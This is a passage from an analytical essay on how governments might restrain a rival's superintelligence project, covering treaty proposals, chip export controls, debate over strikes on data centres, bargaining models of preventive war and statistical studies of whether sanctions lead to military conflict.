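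A member could also leave. It would have to give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would remain open to protective actions afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its weapons program and that sanctions did not stop it. They mention some stronger arrangements that governments might adopt:

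- American and Chinese officials could install kill switches in each other's clusters.
- Chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.
- Members could keep important AI hardware in third countries, which could confiscate it if the owner withdrew.

Any of these would let governments cut off compute almost immediately without bombing. They would also require each state to trust its rivals with the power to shut down part of its economy, and a rival might use that power in an unrelated dispute.

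### When sanctions would be too slow

The exception for emergencies matters a great deal because a state that already has many chips can break the training limit quickly. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations a second. If chips run at half that speed, then N of them reach 10²⁴ operations in

10²⁴ ÷ (N × 4.95 × 10¹⁴) seconds

| H100s | Time to reach the limit |
|---|---|
| 16 | About 4 years |
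| 1,000 | About 23 days |
| 10,000 | About 56 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 6 hours |

The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored because an illegal training run on one would take years, as the top row shows. But a state with 10,000 chips could exceed the limit before the end of the five days it has to answer a complaint.

Building ASI might take far more computation than the limit allows. A run a thousand times larger than the limit would take 10,000 chips more than six years, or a million chips about 23 days. Three weeks is very little time for sanctions to change a government's mind, so leaders could reasonably invoke the emergency exception against a state with enormous data centers as soon as it expelled its inspectors.

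Under *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, members would not have to prove what a state intended, because they assume that any unauthorized AI development beyond the limits is aimed at ASI. This avoids long arguments about motive, but a fairly ordinary commercial model could in principle provoke an attack. The proportionality requirement is the main protection against that.

Scher and colleagues recognize the problem of speed. They write that if members dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for ASI, giving others much longer to intervene. They keep the chips so that people can continue using today's AI, and they rely on good verification and political will to compensate. A government that wanted to depend more on sanctions would have to give up more AI in peacetime.

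### Exclusion from trade and chips

Other proposals make economic exclusion the main penalty. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues suggested an international organization that would certify countries, not companies, as meeting minimum standards for regulating AI. Certified countries would ban imports from uncertified countries of goods whose production relied on AI. They could also refuse to sell specialized chips to uncertified countries, and the organization could make both restrictions a condition of certification.

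The import ban gives governments a reason to comply even if they don't fear AI themselves. A country that exports cars or software would not want to lose customers because its AI laws were lax, and its exporters would lobby for stricter ones. Trager and colleagues modeled the scheme partly on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the prevention of money laundering. In aviation, for example, an international organization sets safety standards, and the United States restricts flights by airlines from countries that fail to meet them.

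Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", published in Lawfare in 2024, relies more on the supply of hardware. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's proposal, members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and use tools such as export controls on chips and cloud computing to keep non-members from undercutting these commitments. The United States and its allies dominated the AI hardware supply chain, so they seemed able to offer access as a reward and withhold it as a penalty.

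Neither proposal includes military force. A state that defied exclusion would go without foreign customers or chips and might fall further behind, but it could carry on with whatever it had. That is tolerable if the danger comes from careless companies in many countries, which both proposals seem designed mainly to address, but much less so if one project could end in catastrophe. Trager and colleagues also limited their scheme to civilian AI, so it would not cover a secret military program.

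Scher and colleagues' draft agreement also uses exclusion: a state that joins can expect security and access to AI infrastructure, and one that stays out loses its chip supply. The draft shares many economic tools with the earlier schemes. The main difference is that Scher and colleagues don't think governments could rely on those tools alone, because a single defiant state might kill everyone.

### A strike as a contingency

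*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), became notorious for proposing an exercise in which officials would imagine China nearing AGI and work out when and how they might step in to prevent it. The proposal takes up one line of the report's nine recommendations. The author, Jacob Stokes, who was a national security official in the Obama administration, also recommends talking to China about AI, keeping American technology out of Chinese AI development, finding better ways to track progress toward AGI, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets there first.

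An exercise would not commit a government to an attack, and officials might finish it convinced that attacking would be a terrible mistake. But the body of the report is more specific than the recommendation. Stokes wants the government to consider whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes could work, including strikes before China has AGI. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as saying that a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's AGI by physical infiltration or cyberattack. He thinks a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, but he is much more worried about bombing. The French technology site Developpez.com quotes him describing strikes as the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

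Stokes went a little further at an online event in early September. According to the Taiwanese outlet i-Media (愛傳媒, 2026), he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need before deciding on extreme measures. He compared this to the early nuclear age, when policymakers learned about the weapons and worked backwards from the science to policy. He was asking only for preparation, though agencies that have prepared for an attack may find it easier to recommend one.

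Some headlines dropped the distinction. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presents Stokes as calling for the bombing. Wilkins's headline, which uses the phrase "time to consider", is more accurate, but the article wrongly describes Stokes as assuming that AGI is inevitable. He makes no judgment about whether AGI will arrive. He imagines a world in which it exists or is imminent and asks what the two governments might do.

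Much of his answer weakens the case for a strike. CNAS concludes that building AGI would not automatically let either country dominate the other. The country that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, military power or influence by using it to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and this might sometimes fail. Suppose AGI would lead to Chinese dominance only one time in five. A strike certain to stop AGI would prevent dominance in that one case but risk war in all five.

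Stokes also warns that AGI might not arrive at a single, visible moment. American leaders might then disagree about whether China was close to AGI, had just reached it or had reached it months earlier, and each case could require a different response. He recommends better tracking alongside the exercise, presumably because it would help with this problem.

Theft would be a less dangerous way for the United States to catch up. Stokes argues that China's alleged record of stealing American technology would justify it, but notes that American intelligence agencies have not organized for that kind of spying in decades.

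### The reaction in Washington and Beijing

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, called strikes on Chinese data centers "the height of recklessness". He said they would risk a war between two nuclear-armed countries over how China might or might not use the buildings later. Stokes acknowledged that an attack could draw both countries into all-out war, but he and Hartung disagree on whether the government should plan for strikes anyway.

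The best-known Chinese reply came from Hu Xijin (胡锡进, 2026), a former editor-in-chief of the nationalist newspaper Global Times, in an article whose title calls for counterattacks on American soil. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and hit American bases and American-owned data centers in the Asia-Pacific. He said it must also hit the United States itself, perhaps with conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. He estimated that each would cost a few hundred million yuan, which he thought China could easily afford.

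Hu wants this threat to prevent a war. He writes that the United States has already used military force to change Venezuela's policy toward China, and geopolitical pressure to make Panama take canal ports away from a Hong Kong company. He thinks the United States might attack Chinese data centers if such methods failed to hold China back, it believed it could hit them, and it expected no military response. China can most easily change the last condition, so he wants American hawks to know in advance that their own country would come under fire. He also urged China to expand its nuclear arsenal beyond 1,000 usable warheads as quickly as possible.

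This is close to the escalation hypothesis, except that the earlier measures he lists already include military force against Venezuela. He considers a strike on China possible if those measures are not enough and fear of retaliation does not deter Washington. But he is retired and speaks for himself. He points out that officials in neither country discuss such scenarios in public, and a government that had to choose might prefer a smaller response. American commanders might mistake the kind of response he proposes for a nuclear attack, a danger Delaney sees in any conventional missile fired at the United States.

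Stokes's report had some of the effects of a threat, although it wasn't one. A single recommendation for an exercise, magnified by headlines, gave a prominent Chinese commentator an argument for more nuclear weapons. Governments that want to keep strikes in reserve face this problem whenever they prepare openly, but secret preparations deter nobody.

### Riding out a rival's AGI

A government could also try to make attacks unnecessary. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), writing for RAND in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, blame much of the danger on the expectation that the first state to achieve AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Leaders who believe this will race as fast as they can, and the race itself may bring disaster. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to cope with AGI whoever gets it first.

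They are inspired by Cold War nuclear strategy. If a country's nuclear force can survive an attack and strike back, the country can wait when a warning might be false, and its enemy gains little by striking first. Submarines carrying nuclear missiles are the standard example of such a force.

For AI, Frelinger and Mueller recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Resilience would reduce what a rival could achieve by sabotaging or bombing American data centers. Countermeasures would make attacking a rival's project less urgent, because the United States would have some hope of defending itself against whatever the project produced. This strategy does not use economic pressure as a first step toward stronger measures, and no act by a rival developer triggers an attack on its laboratories.

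This conflicts with MAIM, which depends on governments leaving their AI projects somewhat exposed so that rivals can stop them. Chinese leaders who feared an American AGI might think they could no longer restrain a more resilient American industry, and might even be tempted to attack before the improvements were finished. Frelinger and Mueller's approach would reassure them only if they believed they could live with an American AGI, and the United States can't easily convince them of that by protecting its own data centers.

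The strategy also depends on having enough time to respond. If a rival's lead in AI took several years to produce military superiority, the United States could study the new weapons and develop countermeasures. If it took weeks, countermeasures might come too late, and leaders who expected this would still want a way to stop the project beforehand.

Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep its options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Their approach offers much less to a government that agrees with Scher and colleagues than to one that fears a more powerful China, because well-protected data centers and better defenses against Chinese weapons would not stop an American company from building a superintelligence that nobody could control.

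## What bargaining theory says about stakes and force

Whether a government should tolerate a rival's AGI project, impose sanctions or bomb it depends on what the government expects to lose by waiting. Since the 1990s, political scientists have studied choices like this with bargaining theory, which treats war as a failed negotiation. The theory explains why a declining state might attack even though war harms both sides. It also shows that higher stakes don't always make an attack more attractive.

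### Why states fight when a deal would be cheaper

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each expects 50 − 10 = 40 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each more than 40. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that such deals exist under very broad conditions. A good explanation of war must therefore show what stops rational leaders from reaching such a deal.

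He finds two main obstacles. States know more than their rivals about their own strength and determination, and they have reasons to misrepresent both. They also face commitment problems, because a state may break an agreement once it would gain by doing so, and no world government can enforce the agreement.

Preventive wars come from commitment problems. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and the declining state would like to accept. But both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has a good chance of winning.

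In Fearon's account, the declining state fears having to accept a worse peace later, whether or not it expects an invasion. German and Austrian leaders worried in 1914 that a stronger Russia would get its way in the Balkans, even if it never attacked them. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but he doesn't think it caused the First World War on its own.

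The argument also doesn't require distrust of the rival's character. The states in Fearon's model understand each other's motives perfectly and still fight. A government could believe that a rival had no wish to conquer anyone and still expect it to drive much harder bargains once it had ASI. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's reasoning to this case and treats commitment problems as a larger source of danger than private information.

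Even if two states can't share AI dominance, that isn't enough to explain a war over it, as Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem*. If a war would give one side the prize 60 percent of the time, both sides would do better to hold a lottery with the same odds and skip the fighting. But the loser of the lottery might not accept the result. Inspections, chips held in third countries and the kill switches that Scher and colleagues discuss are all attempts to solve this problem by making a promise about AI harder to break.

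### Powell's condition

Powell imagines two states that divide a pie of size one in every period. State 1 is rising and state 2 is declining. Either can fight, which destroys part of the pie but secures an expected share of what is left. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

- t is the current period and t+1 the next one.
- δ, the discount factor, is what one unit of benefit in the next period is worth now. It lies between 0 and 1, and is close to 1 for patient states.
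- B is the present value of all the pies, now and in the future, and equals 1/(1 − δ).
- M₁(t) and M₂(t) are what each state can secure for itself by fighting now.
- M₁(t+1) is what state 1 can secure by fighting in the next period, when it is stronger.

The left side measures how much power shifts from one period to the next. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what the two states save by not fighting. War breaks out when the shift is larger than the surplus.

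To prevent an attack, state 1 must offer state 2 at least M₂(t). It can give state 2 all of today's pie, but it can't credibly promise to keep less than M₁(t+1) from the next period onward, because by then it could get that much by fighting. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If that is less than M₂(t), state 2 attacks. Rearranging this inequality gives Powell's condition.

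In a simple case, state 1's chance of winning a war rises once, by Δ, and war permanently destroys a fraction d of the pie. If both states are very patient, the condition becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d

| Share of the pie that war destroys | Rise in state 1's chance of victory needed for war |
|---|---|
| 5% | More than 5 percentage points |
| 10% | More than 11 points |
| 20% | More than 25 points |
| 33% | More than 50 points |
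| 50% | More than 100 points, which is impossible |

In these terms, believing that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage means believing that Δ will be very large. But if the two states are evenly matched today, state 1's chance of victory can rise by at most 50 percentage points, so a preventive war makes sense only if it would destroy less than a third of what they are fighting over. A war that escalated to a large nuclear exchange would surely destroy more. Fearon later argued, in writing about AGI and nuclear weapons, that Δ is smaller than leaders fear if a nuclear-armed loser of the AI race can still retaliate.

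The size of the prize does not appear in the simple condition. Powell measures the loss from war as a share of the prize, so if the prize were a thousand times more valuable, that loss and the gain from fighting now would both be a thousand times larger.

Fearon assumes instead that each state pays a fixed cost for fighting. In his model the declining state attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of victory before and after the shift, and c is the declining state's cost of war. Multiplying the value of the prize by V multiplies the left side by V and leaves the right side alone. As long as δp₂ is greater than p₁, some level of stakes is high enough to make war rational. Powell makes a related point about another of Fearon's models, in which a fixed cost shrinks to almost nothing beside the benefits when states are very patient.

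Higher stakes therefore push states toward war when the losses from fighting are roughly fixed, but may not when those losses grow with the stakes. In a raid on a weak country's data center, the attacker mostly risks aircraft, money and diplomatic trouble, and these losses don't depend much on how valuable AI turns out to be. A war with a nuclear-armed rival, by contrast, puts at risk most of what the attacker hoped to protect.

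In both models, the winner of a war permanently takes the whole prize. A strike on an AI project would be less decisive, because a state that destroyed some data centers would still face the same rival.

Powell shows that his condition also covers some preemptive attacks. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that holds back gives that advantage to its enemy, which is a sudden shift in power. This could happen if two governments each had hackers inside the other's data centers and expected to lose that access once an attack began. However, Fearon doubts that such fears alone are often sufficient to cause a war. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders did not reason that one side would want to attack no matter what deal they reached.

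### Fast and slow rises

Powell's condition compares one period with the next, so the speed of a rise matters as well as its size. As an invented example, suppose each period is a year and the discount factor is 0.9, so that B = 10. War would destroy 20 percent of the pie, and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 30 to 70 percent.

If the declining state fights now, it expects to get 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. If it waits, the rising state can give it the whole pie until the shift is complete. After that, the rising state could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so it will leave the declining state at most 0.44 a year.

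| Length of the rise | Best peaceful offer to the declining state | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Four years, in equal steps | 6.3 | 5.6 |

The declining state attacks if its rival rises quickly, but it can be content with peace if the rival rises more slowly to the same strength. A slower rise gives the two states time for a deal in which the declining state receives most of the benefits early on.

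*Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe 2017) presents a model in which sanctions slow shifts in power that would otherwise lead to preventive war. In the example above, sanctions that stretched the rise from one year to four would be worth imposing if they cost the declining state less than about 70 percent of one year's pie in total. A government that feared a rival's AI could therefore have a strong reason to choose export controls over bombing, because controls that worked would remove the need to bomb.

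In McCormack and Pascoe's model, moderate sanctions reduce the chance of war most, according to *Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, Peace Science Digest's summary of their research. Sanctions in the model reduce consumption in both countries and shift military power toward the sender. Weak sanctions barely change the balance of power, while very harsh ones may lead the target to arm quickly or to attack before the sanctions take effect.

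One of their cases is the American sanctions on Iran during its war with Iraq in the 1980s. Iran relied on Western weapons and spare parts, and Peace Science Digest reports that only 12 of its 500 helicopters were working by the end of the war. Iran also received only 184 of the 1,500 tanks it had ordered before the war. These figures are good evidence that an embargo can weaken an army, but much weaker evidence that this one prevented a war between Iran and the sanctioning countries, since we can't observe what would have happened without it.

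McCormack and Pascoe use the same difficulty to criticize how people judge sanctions. An embargo may have succeeded even if the target became stronger, because without it the target might have become stronger still, or the sender might have gone to war. By this standard, a chip ban could be a success even if China gained a little on the United States each year. The standard is hard to apply, however, because a defender of almost any failed sanction could say that the alternative was worse.

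Sanctions can also reduce the economic damage of a later war. *Can sanctions deter wars?* (Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig, 2026) combines a model of trade with one of diplomacy and war to study Russia and Ukraine. It finds that Ukraine reduced its economic exposure to war by cutting its ties with Russia after 2014, but that this also made conflict more likely. A long chip embargo might have a similar effect on AI rivals, because once the target has learned to do without the sender's technology, both sides have less trade to lose by fighting.

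How much these arguments matter depends on how fast AI progresses. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that economic shifts large and fast enough to provoke a preventive war are exceedingly rare. If AI mainly makes economies grow somewhat faster, as many Chinese experts seem to expect, it probably won't cause such a shift. An intelligence recursion that took months would be much closer to the one-year rise in the example.

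Selling chips to a rival raises a similar problem, because chips are a source of future power. Fearon discusses the transfer of strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, which can make the receiving state strong enough to demand more. In a later model that Powell discusses, states avoid war if each small concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but war becomes possible if one more concession would change it suddenly and sharply. A government that thought AI capability rose smoothly with compute could therefore safely bargain over chip sales year by year, while one that expected the next shipment to take a rival past a decisive threshold would have good reason to refuse the sale.

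### When nobody is sure the project exists

In Fearon's basic model, power shifts without anyone choosing it, as it might through economic growth. But a government chooses whether to build a new weapon, and this can change the result. If the target knows that the sender can detect any forbidden project and will attack it, the target has no reason to start one, so power doesn't shift and there is no war.

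In work from 2014 that they explain on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro focus on cases where the sender can't clearly see what the target is doing. The target may then start a project in the hope of finishing it unnoticed, and the sender may attack on suspicion. Some of these attacks will hit states that have no project. Debs and Monteiro use their theory to explain the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction.

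Higher stakes reduce the evidence a government needs to justify an attack. Let q be the government's estimate of the chance that a forbidden project exists, L its loss if it leaves a real project alone, and c the cost of an attack that would certainly stop the project. The government expects to gain by attacking if qL > c. With a cost of 20 and a loss of 100, it attacks when it puts the chance above 20 percent. With a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 2 percent. If its estimates are accurate, about 98 of every 100 attacks at that threshold would hit targets with no forbidden project.

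The harm an attacker expects to suffer can still prevent an attack. On Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro explain that the United States attacked Iraq and left North Korea alone because North Korea could use its conventional weapons to do terrible damage to the United States and its allies. They also think that nuclear weapons would have changed North Korea's position relatively little. Both considerations apply whether or not the suspicion of a nuclear weapons program is correct, and North Korea did have one.

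A critic replying on the same blog objected that Debs and Monteiro had turned a commitment problem into an information problem. The distinction matters for AI because good inspections could remove the danger if it comes mainly from uncertainty, but could only confirm a shift in power that will happen whatever anyone decides. AI has features of both cases. A state chooses whether to begin an intelligence recursion, but many companies contribute to general AI progress for ordinary commercial reasons, and their government may be unable or unwilling to stop them.

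*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe 2012), a Harvard dissertation, includes a model of nuclear proliferation that Coe wrote with Muhammet Bas. In this model, a state may get nuclear weapons without warning, or its rival may start a war because it mistakenly thinks the state is close to getting them. The state may also delay an agreement, hoping that progress will get it a better one. An AI developer with a promising project could delay for the same reason.

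Coe and Bas also describe two opposing effects of making a preventive attack easier. The target becomes less willing to start a project, but the potential attacker becomes less willing to make concessions for an agreement. Easy sabotage might therefore discourage dangerous AI projects, but it might also lead governments to neglect the inspections and inducements that would make sabotage unnecessary.

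### The cost of containing a rival indefinitely

A state that could deter its rival forever might still decide to fight because deterrence costs too much. Powell cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear arsenal. Eisenhower thought the United States could deter a Soviet attack by always being ready to inflict greater losses. But he feared that if it had to stay ready indefinitely, "the cost would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship.

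The chapter "Costly Peace" in Coe's dissertation treats war, sanctions and arms races as ways to deal with a rival that all bring losses to the state using them. A state fights only when war achieves the most relative to those losses. To explain a war, one must therefore show that the rival can't keep a promise and also why the state didn't choose a way to protect itself with smaller losses.

Coe applies this to the United States and Iraq after 1991. In his model, Iraq can't commit to give up nuclear weapons or to refrain from exploiting them, and the United States can't reliably detect a secret program without containment, which means sanctions, inspections, nearby troops and occasional limited strikes. Containment makes Iraq unlikely to get nuclear weapons, but it is costly to both countries every year. Under the assumptions Coe considers realistic, war occurs if the cost of containment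 exceeds the cost of war, and otherwise containment continues.

Coe argues that containing Iraq became more costly through the 1990s while the expected cost of war fell. He counts military operations, lost trade, the suffering of ordinary Iraqis, and the diplomatic effort needed to keep other countries from abandoning the sanctions as costs of containment. He acknowledges that the war turned out to be much more costly than its supporters expected. His model explains a decision based on those expectations, so the later costs don't refute the model, though they make the decision look worse.

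This is an argument for the escalation hypothesis that doesn't depend on sanctions being weak. Suppose containment works but costs 20 a year. With a discount factor of 0.95, that is equivalent to a cost today of 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400 if containment lasts forever, or about 90 if it lasts five years. A war that cost 200 and ended the problem would cost less than permanent containment but more than five years of it. Leaders who thought they would have to restrict a rival's chips for decades might therefore find force more attractive than leaders who expected a treaty soon.

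But Coe counts any containment still needed after a war as part of the war's cost. If the war in this example left half the burden in place, its total cost would be 200 + 200 = 400, and it would save nothing. A strike on data centers would probably leave more than half, because the attacker would still have to stop an angry rival from buying or making new chips. The argument therefore supports wars that remove a government more than it supports raids on AI projects. A state could hope to remove the government of a weak country, but not that of a nuclear-armed great power.

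### An illustrative choice between tools

A small example brings these considerations together. The numbers are invented and show only how the choice depends on the stakes. A sender picks the tool with the lowest expected loss,

pV + c

Here V is the sender's stakes, p is the chance that the rival's project succeeds despite the tool, and c is what the sender loses by using the tool, including losses from likely retaliation.

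| | p | c | Loss if V = 10 | Loss if V = 100 | Loss if V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 51 | 501 |
| Sabotage | 0.4 | 3 | 7 | 43 | 403 |
| Strike | 0.3 | 40 | 43 | 70 | 340 |

Sanctions are best when V is below 20, sabotage between 20 and 370, and a strike above 370. A sender changes from a mild tool to a harsher one when the stakes exceed

(extra cost of the harsher tool) ÷ (reduction in p)

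A strike is justified over sabotage only if the stakes exceed 37 ÷ 0.1 = 370. This threshold is very high because a strike costs much more than sabotage and is only slightly more likely to work. The result fits the simplest form of the escalation hypothesis.

Small changes to the assumptions have large effects:

| | Sabotage beats sanctions above | A strike beats sabotage above |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | V = 20 | V = 370 |
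| Sanctions are too slow to help much (p = 0.7) | V ≈ 7 | V = 370 |
| A strike only delays the project (p = 0.38) | V = 20 | V = 1,850 |
| Retaliation adds 0.1V to the cost of a strike | V = 20 | Never |

The complaint that sanctions are too slow is an argument for sabotage, but it doesn't affect the choice between sabotage and a strike. That choice depends on what a strike can achieve that sabotage can't. If p is 0.38 instead of 0.3, the stakes must be five times as high to justify a strike, so the case for a strike depends heavily on how long it would delay an AI project.

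If retaliation adds 0.1V to the expected loss from a strike, the total is 0.4V + 40. The expected loss from sabotage is 0.4V + 3, which is lower by 37 at any stakes. If retaliation adds only 0.05V, a strike has the lower expected loss once V exceeds 740. In general, if retaliation adds rV, high enough stakes will justify a strike only if r is less than the amount by which a strike reduces p compared with sabotage.

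Retaliation is likely to grow with the stakes when the target is a great power. Leaders who think ASI will decide their country's future will be angrier about losing the chance to build it, and more willing to risk a wider war to regain that chance. They may also attack the sender's AI projects, which are worth more when the stakes are higher. A small state may be just as angry but have few ways to hurt the sender. Higher stakes are therefore more likely to lead to strikes on weak states than on nuclear-armed ones.

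The same objection could apply to sabotage. A target that traced a damaging cyberattack might retaliate as fiercely as it would after a missile strike. The sender's expected harm would then be the harm from retaliation multiplied by the chance of discovery, which favors small, deniable operations and makes a campaign large enough to stop ASI more dangerous.

### Combined tools, anticipation and mistakes

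The example makes the sender choose one tool, although a government could use several. If the tools work independently and the project would certainly succeed if left alone, sanctions and sabotage together leave it a 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 chance of success, at a cost of 4. This combination is better than sanctions alone once V exceeds 10, and the sender never has a reason to use sabotage without sanctions. Adding a strike reduces the chance of success to 0.06 at an additional cost of 40, which is worthwhile above V = 286, a lower threshold than when the sender can use only one tool.

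Independence is a generous assumption, however, because a target that had suffered sabotage might have moved its chips underground. If adding a strike reduced the chance of success only from 0.2 to 0.15, the stakes would have to exceed 800.

The example also ignores that the target can anticipate an attack. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state doesn't reduce its expected future power to reassure its rivals. States have created demilitarized zones and abandoned weapons programs for this reason. Fearon similarly notes that European states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains. An AI leader could make some preventive attacks unnecessary by limiting its training runs or sharing its best systems. But it would have to make these concessions hard to reverse, or its rivals would face the original commitment problem again. It might instead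 hurry to finish before anyone was ready to attack.

Leaders can be wrong about every number in the example. At V = 1,000, a government that believes a strike will leave the project a 30 percent chance of success prefers the strike to sabotage. If the true chance is 38 percent, the strike's expected loss is 420, compared with 403 for sabotage. Mistakes about the stakes can be worse. A government that thinks V is 1,000 when it is 100 will choose a strike with an expected loss of 70 over sabotage, whose expected loss is 43.

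Finally, the people in a government can have different estimates of V. Powell describes a ruling faction that is more likely to stay in power if it fights and wins than if it accepts a settlement. It may choose war even though the country as a whole would be better off at peace, because its domestic opponents can't promise to compensate it for losing office. Leaders in this position might think a strike worthwhile even if it did little to slow a rival's AI, because their own jobs would also be at stake.

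## Statistics and survey experiments on sanctions and preventive force

In bargaining models, sanctions can replace a war or lead up to one, depending on the values assumed. Political scientists have looked for an answer by matching lists of past sanctions with lists of past military conflicts. They have also collected cases in which states attacked a nuclear program, and surveyed the public about whether they would support such an attack.

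### Does force follow sanctions?

Most of these studies count militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another, up to and including war. The category is broad, so a finding that sanctions lead to disputes doesn't mean that sanctions usually lead to war.

Lektzian and Sprecher (2007), in *Sanctions, Signals, and Militarized Conflict*, found that military force becomes significantly more likely after a state imposes sanctions, especially if that state is a democracy. They attribute this to the signals that sanctions send. In a democracy, voters and companies press for sanctions that cost them little, so the target concludes that the sender doesn't care much and holds out. The leader who announced the sanctions will then look weak to voters if nothing happens, and may use force to avoid an embarrassing retreat.

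On this account, sanctions can escalate into unintended fighting even when the stakes are modest. A chip ban that costs the sender's own companies a lot of sales should carry less of this risk, because the target can see that the sender is serious.

Later studies mostly confirm the basic pattern. *Economic Sanctions and Militarized Disputes* (2021) compared pairs of states from 1950 to 2005 and found that pairs in which one state sanctioned the other were more likely than other pairs to end up in a military dispute. Conflict may also lead to sanctions, since governments often sanction states they are already fighting. Kim (2020), in *Relationship between Economic Sanctions and Militarized Conflict Focusing on Reciprocal Causation*, therefore estimated both effects together for 1945 to 2001 and found that sanctions and conflict each made the other more likely.

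Sanctions may also encourage attacks by outsiders. *Sanctioning violence*, which covers 1914 to 2000, found that states with no part in the sanctions were more likely to start disputes with a sanctioned country. It argues that sanctions make violence against the target more acceptable. But a government that provokes sanctions from one country has often antagonized others too, so those countries may have had their own reasons to attack.

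The pattern may not hold in every period. *The Causality between Economic Sanctions and Militarized Conflict* (2023) tested whether a worldwide rise in sanctions helps predict a later rise in disputes. In data from 1945 to 2014, it did so only after the Cold War. Because the study uses worldwide totals, sanctions on one country followed by a dispute between two others would count as evidence of a link.

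### From threat to sanctions to force

*What Economic Sanctions Signal* (Venteicher 2009), a dissertation that follows disputes from the first threat of sanctions to the use of force, has the most detailed figures. Venteicher found 639 sanctions by one state against another between 1971 and 2000. In 183 cases, or 29 percent, the sender started a militarized dispute with the target within a year. The figure was about 1 percent for pairs of states with no sanctions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because he counted every year in which a sanction remained in place, so a long embargo had many chances to precede a dispute.

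Venteicher thinks states escalate deliberately. They try the cheapest tool first and move to a more expensive one if the target refuses to give in and the issue matters enough. In his model, x is the value of the issue to the sender, p its chance of winning a fight, c the cost of fighting, g the trade it loses through sanctions, and a the political cost of backing down. Against a target that will not yield, the sender

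- threatens sanctions if x > (g + c)/p
- imposes them if x > (g + c − a)/p
- uses force if x > (c − a)/p

With invented values of p = 0.5, c = 20, g = 5 and a = 3, these thresholds are 50, 44 and 34. They fall at each step because a sender that has made a threat would be penalized for retreating, and one that has imposed sanctions has already lost the trade. A sender willing to sanction a stubborn target is therefore always willing to fight it.

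That result depends on Venteicher's assumption that a sender whose sanctions have failed must either use force or back down. A real government can also keep the sanctions in place, as the United States did with Cuba through all 30 years of his data. A chip embargo could also continue for years.

To test whether commitment matters, Venteicher used ratings of how firmly the sender stood behind its threat. A statement that sanctions were under consideration counted as weak commitment, while a promise to impose them unless the target changed course counted as strong. His counts of what happened next give these shares:

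| Sender's commitment | Threats | Target gave in | Sender backed down | Sender imposed sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 99 | 4% | 67% | 29% |
| Moderate | 244 | 20% | 17% | 63% |
| Strong | 211 | 39% | 5% | 56% |

In his regression, stronger commitment also goes with a higher chance of sanctions, but the result is harder to interpret. He reports that the chance of sanctions after a threat rises from 21 percent with weak commitment to 73 percent with moderate commitment, yet the coefficient he prints, about 0.3, would raise the odds by only about a third. The simple counts are therefore a safer guide.

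More committed senders also seem more likely to go on to use force. Among the sanctions that followed a threat, weakly committed senders started no military disputes, moderately committed senders started 27, and strongly committed senders started 46. Dividing by the number of sanctions in each group gives very rough rates of 18 percent for moderate commitment and 39 percent for strong commitment.

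This is the best statistical support for the idea that higher stakes push governments past sanctions, but none of these studies measures the stakes directly. A government's public statements are an imperfect guide to what it fears losing, because it may exaggerate to frighten the target or stay quiet about a vital interest to avoid panic.

Venteicher's measure of the target's stakes is even cruder, because it depends only on the type of issue. Disputes over weapons proliferation count as high stakes, attempts to deny a state strategic materials as moderate, and disputes over trade practices as low. An embargo on AI chips could count as moderate or high depending on how the researcher labeled it, even if the target's leaders believed their country's survival was at risk.

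### Runaway sanctions or a deliberate sequence

If sanctions tend to make it hard for leaders to back down, as Lektzian and Sprecher argue, a government in a dispute over AI could avoid a war by not imposing them. If leaders instead escalate because they care about the issue, as Venteicher argues, a government that skipped sanctions might use force sooner.

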